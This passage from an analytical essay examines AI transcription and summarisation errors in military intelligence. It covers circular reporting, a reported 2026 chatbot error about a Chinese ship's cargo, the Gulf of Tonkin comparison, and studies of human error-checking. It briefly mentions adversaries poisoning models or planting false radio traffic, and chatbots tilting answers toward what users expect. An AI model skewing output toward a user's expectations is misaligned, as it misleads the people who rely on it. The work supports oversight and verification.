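Radio traffic is more like the *Minuteman* meetings, so on a military net, transcription errors will probably do more harm than the summariser's errors, at least until someone trains the recogniser on that net's speech. Both studies used models that are now old, and the *Minuteman* team improved its transcripts by moving to a larger version of Whisper.

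*Automatic Speech Summarisation* (2020), a review of the research up to that time, noted that most studies of summarisers assume the transcript is correct, although recognisers could get up to 40% of words wrong. A summariser will therefore probably make more errors than its published error rate suggests when a headquarters feeds it machine transcripts.

### One report that looks like three

Repetition can also make one sighting look like several. For example, after the patrol sees two trucks north of the crossing, its company reports the sighting, the battalion puts it in the evening situation report, and the brigade's intelligence section mentions it in a summary. The next morning, a watch officer asks a language model what the headquarters knows about enemy supply near the crossing. The search step finds all three documents. The model may then write that "multiple reports indicate enemy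 resupply at the crossing", even though all three describe one patrol's sighting of two trucks.

Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. It can change a decision because independent reports deserve to shift a reader's opinion far more than copies do. Suppose a staff officer starts out thinking there is a one in five chance that the enemy is resupplying at the crossing, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that such a report is four times as likely to arrive if the enemy is doing so than if it isn't. One report multiplies the odds by 4 and makes them even:

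1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%

Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 three times:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of about 94%

An officer who mistakes three copies for three sightings ends up at 94% when the evidence justifies only 50%.

Human staffs make this mistake too, but they sometimes recognise a copied sentence. A language model rewords each version, so the copies no longer share the phrases that would reveal their common source. The rewording can also strengthen the claim, as Belem and colleagues found when they had a model paraphrase radiology findings five times over. The latest copy may then look like a better report than the original. If the headquarters stores the model's answer in the database it searches, a later search can return that answer as a fourth report.

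Agreement between two headquarters is weaker evidence than it seems if both put the same documents into the same model, because the model may misread them the same way both times.

The remedy is to count original sources instead of documents, which requires a record of where each statement came from. Intelligence rules require endnotes that would allow this, but the rules do not cover most of what a battalion writes. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of US intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of publicly or commercially available material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that analysts had to be able to mark "with absolute certainty" where information came from. That is harder with radio traffic than with news articles, because a transcript line often identifies the speaker only by a call sign, which the speech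 recogniser may have got wrong.

An enemy can also introduce errors deliberately. In 1944 the Allies used false radio traffic to help simulate an army group that did not exist. Software that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepts will process planted messages along with real ones. If an enemy sends versions of the same lie on several frequencies, the summary could say "several intercepts indicate" that it is true. A human listener might notice that a supposedly frightened soldier sounds as if he is reading from a script, but the transcript contains only his words.

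Fortune also mentioned the worry that adversaries could poison, or tamper with, the agencies' models. Planting false traffic, by contrast, requires no access to anybody's computers. There is no public account of an enemy fooling a military summariser with false traffic, so it is hard to say how well it would work.

### How many facts get through three stages

Suppose a radio message passes through a transcript, a summary and a briefing, and that each stage preserves 95% of the critical facts it receives. The share that reaches the commander intact is

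0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

or about 86 facts in every 100. Fourteen are missing or wrong, though every stage could truthfully claim 95%.

The sum assumes that each stage does as well on the previous stage's output as it did in testing, which probably used clean text. It may do better or worse. Facts that survive transcription may be the ones people said clearly and in standard words, and these may also be easier to summarise. In the best case, the later stages would lose nothing more and 95 facts would arrive. But a summariser may do worse on a garbled transcript than on the clean text its developers used. The table shows how much the result depends on these differences.

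| Transcript keeps | Summary keeps | Briefing keeps | Critical facts that arrive, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 86 |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 77 |
| 73% | 95% | 95% | 66 |
| 73% | 100% | 100% | 73 |

The 73% comes from the best adapted recogniser on Chicago police radio, which had a word error rate of about 27%. The figure is rough because word error rate covers all words, not just critical ones. If it is close, perfecting both later stages would raise the total only from 66% to 73%, so a headquarters in that position should spend its money on the recogniser or on better radios.

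A commander usually needs several facts from the same message. If a spot report contains five critical facts and each independently has an 85.7% chance of surviving, the chance that all five do is 0.857^5, or about 46%. The true figure would probably be higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same reports.

The calculation also leaves out invented facts. If every stage added two false statements for each 100 facts in the original message, and later stages kept them as readily as true ones, the briefing would contain about 86 true statements and 6 false ones, and the commander could not tell from reading it which were false.

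Finally, it treats every loss as permanent. That is true of software that works only from the previous stage's text, but a person can recover a lost fact at any stage by contacting the patrol again, and a second patrol can restore it by reporting the same thing.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

According to CNN, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report that AI had helped produce. CNN published this account on September 18, 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

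An analyst in the US special operations forces asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence" (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals), according to the passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Its answer was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

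The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They learned that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

All of this comes from four anonymous sources. According to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other person, said that aircraft were airborne. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

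Nobody in authority has confirmed or denied the story. Raw Story reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, while *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that they did not respond. A defence official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, according to *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026). The case also led senators to write a letter.

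Accounts differ on where the analyst worked. Raw Story places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, headquartered in Hawaii. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes an analyst at Special Operations Command who used information from the Pacific command. CNN, as quoted by Slashdot, refers only to "a special operations command analyst". If the analyst was in Hawaii, the people preparing the operation were probably many time zones away and would have known the report only as a document.

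Several details that would explain the error are not public. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst's question is also unknown. A model is more likely to answer correctly if it is asked a neutral question about the cargo than if it is asked to find signs of nuclear material. The chatbot may have merged two shipments, turned "could be used in" into "is for", or invented the link, and each of these faults would need a different remedy.

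The case is also an imperfect example of a bad summary, because the analyst first asked the chatbot to work out what the cargo was, which is analysis, and then used AI to write up the answer. It therefore offers no evidence of how often software misstates a patrol's report when condensing it. It is relevant to summarising mainly because the second step turned a chatbot's answer into a document that looked like any other intelligence report.

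Schuler points out that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Military readers use the format as a quick sign of quality. Until recently this was reasonable, because a finished report took a trained person hours to write, and that person would normally have thought about the evidence while writing. Software can now produce the same headings and measured tone in a minute, from any input, so the format no longer indicates how much thought went into a report. Readers may still trust it out of habit.

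The reason officials looked again also matters, but CNN's sources apparently did not explain it. If somebody has to review the underlying intelligence for every boarding, then a safeguard worked, though very late. If one officer happened to have doubts, it was luck, and another false report may get through. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output, which makes luck a little more plausible. Why earlier readers accepted the report is a separate question about how people treat machine output in general.

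The error passed through very few stages. The chatbot got the cargo wrong once, and the software that formatted the report did not need to add anything. Multiplying preservation rates is of little use in such a case, because a single false fact at the start was enough. The opposite failure, in which a true fact never arrives, seems to have contributed to the strike on a school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found the military had missed an analyst's note.

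### What happened to CNN's own story

Within about a day of CNN's report, at least seven other outlets had carried the story. Some sought their own comment, but none reported a new source for the events, so all of the articles, at least eight including CNN's, relied on one original investigation. A language model that searched the news for the incident could easily describe it as "widely reported", which would be true but would add nothing to the evidence.

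The retellings also changed some details, although journalists presumably wrote them without much help from software.

| Detail | CNN, as Slashdot quotes it | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered the problem | Officials who looked into an analyst's report | An analyst (The Jerusalem Post) |
| Who said aircraft were airborne | One of the two sources on the boarding party, and one other | "The two other sources" (The Jerusalem Post); all four (Ynet) |
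| Who misidentified the cargo | The chatbot | The analyst (The Straits Times, in its one-line description) |

The top row shows a merging error. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, officials examined an analyst's report and found that AI had helped to write it. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations command analyst finds that AI had generated the report. This version credits the discovery to the person who caused the problem, and nearly every word in it comes from CNN's version. A commander who read only the Post's version might decide that analysts already check AI output well enough.

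The middle row shows a small case of false corroboration. In CNN's version, one person vouched for both the claim about the boarding party and the claim about the aircraft, so the two claims partly depend on the same witness. The Jerusalem Post attributes each claim to a separate pair of witnesses, and Ynet attributes both claims to all four.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carried the news agency AFP's version of the story, correctly blames the chatbot in its main text, but the one-line description attached to the page blames the analyst. Search results are likely to show that description.

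### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

People have made the same kinds of error in intelligence reports with far worse results. On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, the Navy reported a second attack, on two destroyers, but this attack never happened. President Lyndon Johnson cited the supposed attack to persuade Congress to pass the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave him wide authority to use force in Southeast Asia.

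Much of the apparent proof came from foreign communications intercepted by the National Security Agency (NSA). In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a classified 2001 article that the NSA released in 2005, agency historian Robert Hanyok reexamined the intercepts and described how the NSA had handled them.

According to Hanyok, the largest fault was that the agency's summary reports left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts. The missing intercepts showed that North Vietnam's navy was mostly occupied that night with salvaging the boats damaged on August 2. Readers couldn't have noticed the gap, because nothing in the summaries indicated that other intercepts existed.

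In the few reports that did suggest an attack, Hanyok found serious errors of analysis, unexplained changes in translation, and one translation that joined two unrelated messages. Joining them was the same error as putting the armed men from the mill into the trucks at the crossing. The joined translation became the administration's main evidence for the attack and helped take the country into a war.

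Hanyok did not think these were all honest mistakes. A news report reproduced in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* quotes his charge in the article that intelligence officers "deliberately skewed" the evidence. An earlier report, published while the article was still secret, cited two people familiar with it who said that officers were covering up their own errors. In the article itself, Hanyok describes people trying to support the Navy's claim of an attack and rejects the idea of a conspiracy at every level.

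The NSA's director of policy, Louis Giles, disputed parts of this in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Giles accepted that Hanyok had made an even more convincing case that no second attack took place, but disagreed with him about how the agency had treated the evidence. Hanyok answered in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). The motives remain in dispute, though both men accept that the agency was wrong to conclude there had been a second attack.

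### What software adds to an old problem

The comparison with 1964 makes it hard to blame AI alone for the error about the Chinese ship. In both cases, a confident report reached people who could use force, while the material that would have corrected it was in government files. Officials in 2026 checked again before anyone boarded the ship, whereas in 1964 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the day after the supposed attack.

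Unlike the NSA's analysts in 1964, a language model has no motive to support a particular claim, but its output can still lean towards what its user seems to expect. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, usually wrote a summary even when the documents contained nothing on the requested topic. If an analyst already suspects that a ship is carrying something dangerous, the wording of the question may be enough to make the model confirm that suspicion.

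Speed also matters. Ornedo reports that one of CNN's sources said "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Producing a false report in 1964 took intercept operators, translators and analysts, whereas in 2026 one analyst and a chatbot were apparently enough. When software replaces a person in the chain, it removes a source of delay and human error, but also someone who might have questioned the report.

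Software is also harder to question than a person about what it did. An investigator in 1964 could ask a translator why two messages had become one, and the translator might remember, or might lie. A chatbot will also give a reason, but it generates that reason only when asked, and it may have little to do with how the chatbot reached its answer. If somebody kept a log of the question, the documents the search step found and the original output, that log is far more useful than the chatbot's explanation.

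A model with access to all the intercepts could also have helped in 1964 by listing, within minutes, any that did not fit the story of an attack. That is a much better use of a model than asking it for a summary, since models are better at checking a stated claim against a text than at noticing what a summary has left out. But such a list helps only if someone wants the contrary evidence, and in Hanyok's account the people writing the reports did not want it.

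Hanyok could reconstruct all this 37 years later because the NSA had kept the original intercepts. A headquarters that saves the summary but deletes the radio recording will not be able to do the same.

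## Whether operators notice the errors

The false report about the Chinese ship circulated across the military before officials examined it closely. Armed forces rely on someone checking AI output much earlier. The U.S. Marine Corps, for example, orders users of GenAI.mil to verify its output before any official use. How well this protects against errors depends on the share that checkers find, and published figures range from about a fifth to almost nine-tenths.

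### What it takes to catch an error

A summary might place "four armed men with two trucks" north of the crossing when the men were on foot at the mill. The line is plausible and in good English. To catch the mistake, an operator has to open the original reports or call the people who sent them, which takes access and time. An operator who has followed the patrols all day may remember that the armed men were somewhere else. The operator also needs a reason to doubt this line rather than the thirty others in the same summary.

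Time is often the scarcest resource for catching errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, one person would need 75 hours to check a thousand summaries.

An operator can find a fabrication by checking each claim against the sources. This method fails for omissions, such as the engineers' missing warning about the bridge, because every sentence in the summary may be correct. To find an omission, the operator has to read the sources and decide what matters in them, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

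Evidence from medicine mostly fits this. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revised names, doses and test details, which are visible on the page. O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulations that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. However, in the study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. Doctors know what a consultation should cover, so they can check a note against a mental list. A watch officer has a similar list for a standard spot report, but probably not for a free-form summary of forty reports.

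### Hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a person checks summaries. The hit rate is the share of wrong summaries the person stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct summaries the person stops.

Suppose a headquarters produces 1,000 summaries and 10 of them are seriously wrong. A checker with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% gets these results:

wrong summaries stopped: 10 × 0.60 = 6

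wrong summaries let through: 10 − 6 = 4

sound summaries held up: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

The checker stops 56 of the 1,000 summaries, and only about one in nine of those is seriously wrong. If the 1,000 summaries cover five days and each stop takes ten minutes to sort out, the watch spends nearly two hours a day on stopped summaries, most of which had no serious errors. One of the summaries delayed this way might be an urgent warning. An operator who has called patrols eight times without finding a serious error may also hesitate to call again.

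The table compares this checker with a hurried one and a suspicious one. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong summaries let through | Sound summaries held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 30% | 1% | 7 | 10 |
| As above | 60% | 5% | 4 | 50 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 20% | 1 | 198 |

Telling staff to be more careful may only make them more suspicious. In this example, the suspicious checker catches three more wrong summaries than the middle checker but also delays almost 150 more accurate ones. To raise the hit rate without causing more false alarms, a checker needs better information, such as quicker access to the sources.

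Adding a second checker with the same rates, working independently, would raise the share of faulty summaries caught to 84%, and the two checkers would together delay about 97 sound ones. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because two people reading the same fluent summary are likely to overlook the same omission, such as a missing bridge.

Better software does not remove the problem either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Suppose a model produces 10 wrong summaries per thousand and the checker catches 60% of them. If an improved model produces only 5, but the checker relaxes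 and catches 20%, four wrong summaries per thousand get through in both cases.

### Correcting transcripts and medical drafts

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) is the closest test of an operator reading a live transcript. In the study, 36 people from several universities corrected Whisper's transcripts of three-minute recordings in their native German. Participants could hear the audio only once, as a radio operator does unless the sender repeats the message. The transcripts started with word error rates of about 6%.

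Participants cut the word error rate by about 47%. In a recording of average length, that would reduce roughly 28 errors to 15, leaving about five a minute. Highlighting doubtful words made no significant difference. The participants may have skipped harmless errors on purpose, so they could have caught a larger share of the errors in critical words. But they did not have to work with gunfire in the background or listen to a second radio net.

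People working in groups did not do better. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups correcting live transcripts cut the word error rate by a third, from 9.3% to 6.2%. Thirty-one participants described the task as stressful or demanding, while 13 found it relaxing or easy.

Results for doctors checking written drafts range from very bad to very good. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 machine-written draft replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed the problems in two-thirds of these four drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem.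 Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

If operators caught one-third of the bad summaries, six or seven of the ten in the earlier example would still reach the commander. Operators in a headquarters might miss an even larger share. More than a fifth of the doctors' drafts were faulty, and operators who see only one bad summary in a hundred have less reason to stay alert.

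O'Kane and colleagues report a much better result for notes produced with speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be partly because clinicians usually said or heard the words in their own notes, so they could compare the text with their memory. The errors were also common enough that reviewers would expect to find some. Division staff who read a summary of a distant patrol's report have neither advantage and are closer to the position of the doctors who missed two-thirds.

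### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten scored rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

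In most rounds a team-mate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification. The researchers decided at random whether this advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or switch, and they switched about 23% of the time.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. The effect is modest, and switching was not always a mistake because the advice was often correct. The results are therefore weaker evidence about who failed to notice errors than about who was easily swayed by advice.

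Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and analyzed right and wrong advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong AI answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

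These figures are encouraging, but they probably understate the problem for summaries. Participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an operator usually sees the machine's summary first and may never form an independent view of the reports behind it. The researchers also acknowledge that the aircraft task could not test what happens when a machine omits something.

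### Soldiers using deepCOM

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) examined a task closer to staff work. It tested deepCOM, a demonstration tool that uses a large language model to answer questions from a collection of documents, cite its sources and summarise each text. The participants were serving German soldiers taking a master's course in intelligence, not experienced analysts.

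Each participant had 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, using the same 50 news articles. All the articles mentioned Syria and poison gas, but only about a third were directly useful. Fourteen soldiers had the AI functions, and 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts answered the same questions without AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours 49 minutes on average. The researchers used the analysts' answers as the standard.

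The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The advantage was clear for short factual questions, such as how many people an event had affected. The researchers found no significant difference for questions that needed an argument.

Two of the questions were trick questions to which the correct answer was "none." One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit.

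The published results do not include the number of soldiers who copied those answers. But the AI group outscored the other group on every item except one, so it must have done better on at least one of the two traps. Some soldiers therefore seem to have noticed that the tool was wrong, or at least that its cited source did not support the answer. However, the other group may have scored lower only because it ran out of time. The experiment is good evidence that such a tool speeds up fact-finding, but with 29 participants and two traps, it shows little about whether users catch the tool's mistakes.

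The soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgments than those without it, even though their answers were better. In a much larger study of chatbot users, confidence went up even when the answers got worse.

### Accepting a chatbot's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who could consult a chatbot while solving short problems with an intuitive but wrong answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got about 46% of the answers right. With a chatbot available, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong.

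Participants opened the chatbot on more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones, a hit rate of about 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Many of the problems contained everything needed to work out the answer, so lack of access to the source does not explain the missed errors. Having a chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

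Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* said the study showed that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The results are better explained by users not noticing the errors, which is worse for a headquarters because nobody would report them.

The people in these experiments were solving puzzles, and those who opened the chatbot may have been the ones who were already stuck. An officer handling an order to fire has stronger reasons to be careful. But officers also tend to consult a tool when they don't know the answer, and then they have trouble judging its output.

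A tool may also turn "unknown" into an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. "Unknown" is often the correct entry in a situation report, and a commander can respond to it by sending another patrol.

### Fluency, time pressure and workload

Fluent writing seems likely to make people accept wrong output, but the evidence is indirect. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) argues that people mistake smooth wording for sound reasoning, but does not test this in an experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning ability were more likely to accept its advice. The study did not show which caused which. A proper test would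 put the same error into a clumsy text and a polished one and compare how many readers caught it.

Time pressure affects performance more clearly than it affects trust. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave limited the time for each answer. The limit lowered overall performance, but correct advice from the chatbot made up for some of the loss. Wrong advice harmed accuracy with or without the limit. A hurried staff therefore has good reason to use such a tool, which makes it harder to insist on slow checks.

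In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time available and how much of the aircraft participants could see, so the result could reflect haste, poor information, or both. The researchers did not set out to measure the effect of time pressure, because they thought earlier work had already established it well.

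Workload is separate from time pressure, since a person with ten minutes for a summary may also have three radios to listen to. None of these experiments gave participants a second task to do at the same time. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), a study of people who listened for errors in their transcribed speech, warns that noise and distractions could affect detection and leaves the question to later research. A busy operator probably catches fewer errors than Kuhn and colleagues' participants did, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

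### Rank, expertise and training

None of these studies compared ranks. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers, who differ from cadets in age and experience. Rank may matter less for spotting an error than for acting on it. A corporal who suspects a mistake in a brigade summary has to persuade someone more senior to hold the summary back, while a general who doubts a line can ask about it.

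Senior officers also set the procedures that others follow. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff follow standing instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from any operator's bias. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification functions failed, and established practice favoured leaving the automated settings on.

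Expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will notice errors, since the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The experiment included only doctors, so it didn't measure how much worse laypeople would have done. Expertise can also fade. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study which reported that repeatedly deferring to an algorithm could make doctors worse at endoscopy without it. Experienced radio operators may check transcripts well because they spent years writing logs by hand, practice that the next generation may not get if they only read transcripts.

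The West Point results are the best evidence that training helps, but they don't show which kind of training does. The cadets knew more about AI. About 14% answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.3% of the 9,000 people in the earlier survey. They were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in practice against 52% for the civilians, who did little better than guessing. But neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group people were in.

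Something else about the cadets may therefore explain the difference, such as how the academy selects them. The dates may also matter, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. The researchers argue that the comparison is still valid despite the gap, since the aircraft task had not changed.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made little difference to how often the civilians switched. The cadets' response suggests that training operators on where a tool has failed in tests could be useful. They would then have a reason to doubt particular lines, such as any containing a grid reference, and could spend their limited time checking those.

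### Correct output that people throw away

Distrust can also cause harm. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An operator who ignores a correct transcript because the last one was nonsense could make a similar mistake.

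Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably much too high. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in four rounds out of nine, so there were about 524 easier trials with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. Many of the rejections would then be cases in which a cadet was already right, received advice that agreed, and kept the answer.

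SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reports that sceptical managers in intelligence analysis had banned generative AI or severely limited it, partly because they doubted that it added much to the work of highly trained analysts. Some allowed it only for narrow uses such as summarising documents. Models of that period often left things out, so the managers' distrust may have been reasonable.

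In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies that software drafted for them. This is weak evidence that they rejected good drafts, because the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, and the study's summary does not include the number of unused drafts that were correct. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after the developers improved the instructions to the model, which suggests that the professionals used more drafts because the drafts were better.

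Drafts take time to read even when they go unused. Headquarters staff who read a machine's draft and then write their own take longer than they would have without the tool.

### Is a human check enough?

Suppliers and officials often answer worries about errors by saying that a person reviews the output. Published evidence suggests that review reduces errors but does not make the output safe. Reviewers of transcripts removed between a third and a half of the errors, and doctors in one experiment missed most of the faulty drafts. The best result came from medical notes whose authors had probably been in the room. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

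The usual reply, that people check human-written reports poorly too, is true. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which staff never wrote down 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. A full transcript would have kept some of these. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also notes that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care documentation.

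The fair comparison is between the errors that reach the commander under each arrangement:

errors that get through = errors made × (1 − hit rate)

Suppose human writers produce 30 seriously wrong summaries per thousand, a model produces 10, and checkers catch a third of each. Then 20 of the wrong human summaries get through, and about 7 of the model's. If people do check both equally badly, whichever source produces fewer seriously wrong summaries is safer.

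But checkers may catch a different share of human errors than of model errors. A sergeant who writes a summary by hand has to read the reports first, and may notice that two of them conflict. When a model writes the summary, that reading doesn't happen unless the operator does it separately. If checkers caught 80% of the human errors, because they know which colleagues are careless and can ask them what they meant, only 6 would get through, slightly fewer than with the model. A headquarters may also order five times as many summaries if they are easy to produce, and at the same rates the model's 7 errors would become 33.

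The reply is therefore an argument against banning these tools for being imperfect. It does not support the claim that a human check makes them safe, because it includes the concession that such checks are weak.

### Whether armed forces measure detection

There is little public sign that operators notice the errors. In March 2026, Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users sharp or monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI for combat told the outlet that, given the pace and urgency of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for its modernisation, said that users need to be able to critique what AI shows them and avoid being misled by it.

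In *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air University research question, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing ask how anyone can verify that machine-written intelligence summaries are trustworthy and follow the rules for analysts. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues described their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Armed forces may hold unpublished results, but the figures the Pentagon has announced for GenAI.mil count users and prompts, not whether users notice errors.

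Detection would not be hard to measure. During an exercise, a headquarters could plant known errors in its summaries, including omissions, and record how many the operators caught and how many accurate summaries they delayed. It would need to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If operators caught 6 out of 10, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. If they caught 60 out of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%.

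## Interface designs that help people check

People check more when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed a machine's suggestions and corrected the wrong ones less often when correcting them took extra effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI advice only when checking was less work than doing the task alone. An operator at headquarters may have ten seconds to spare, so the display has to make it quick to get from a line of text to the original report or recording.

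### Playing the audio behind a word

With playback, the operator clicks a word in the transcript and hears the second or two of recording around it. This is fairly easy to build, because systems such as WhisperX already store the time of each word. Playback can quickly settle many substitutions, and it exposes fabrications, since clicking an invented "yes" plays only hiss. Dropped words are harder to catch because the operator has nothing to click. A strip under the text showing the loudness of the recording would help, since the operator could notice three seconds of speech with no matching words.

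An operator who replays six words in each of 40 reports, at five seconds per word, would spend 20 minutes replaying audio and couldn't give the live net full attention during that time. The Naval Surface Warfare Center listed similar problems for sailors who turn to text chat in loud spaces: they use the tactical system less and spend more time waiting for answers. The center planned to track eye movements and workload while sailors tried a transcript display, but its 2021 slides contain no results from tests with people. Kuhn and colleagues deliberately left replay out of their correction experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how many more errors people would catch with replay.

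### Shading doubtful words

Many speech recognisers score each word from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be right. A display can shade or underline low-scoring words to point the operator to substitutions and invented words.

Kuhn and colleagues tested such scores from nine recognisers. For each transcript they used the cut-off that worked best, which nobody could know in advance. Even so, depending on the recogniser, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36% to 64% of the errors. Dropped words had no score, so shading cannot mark a missing "not".

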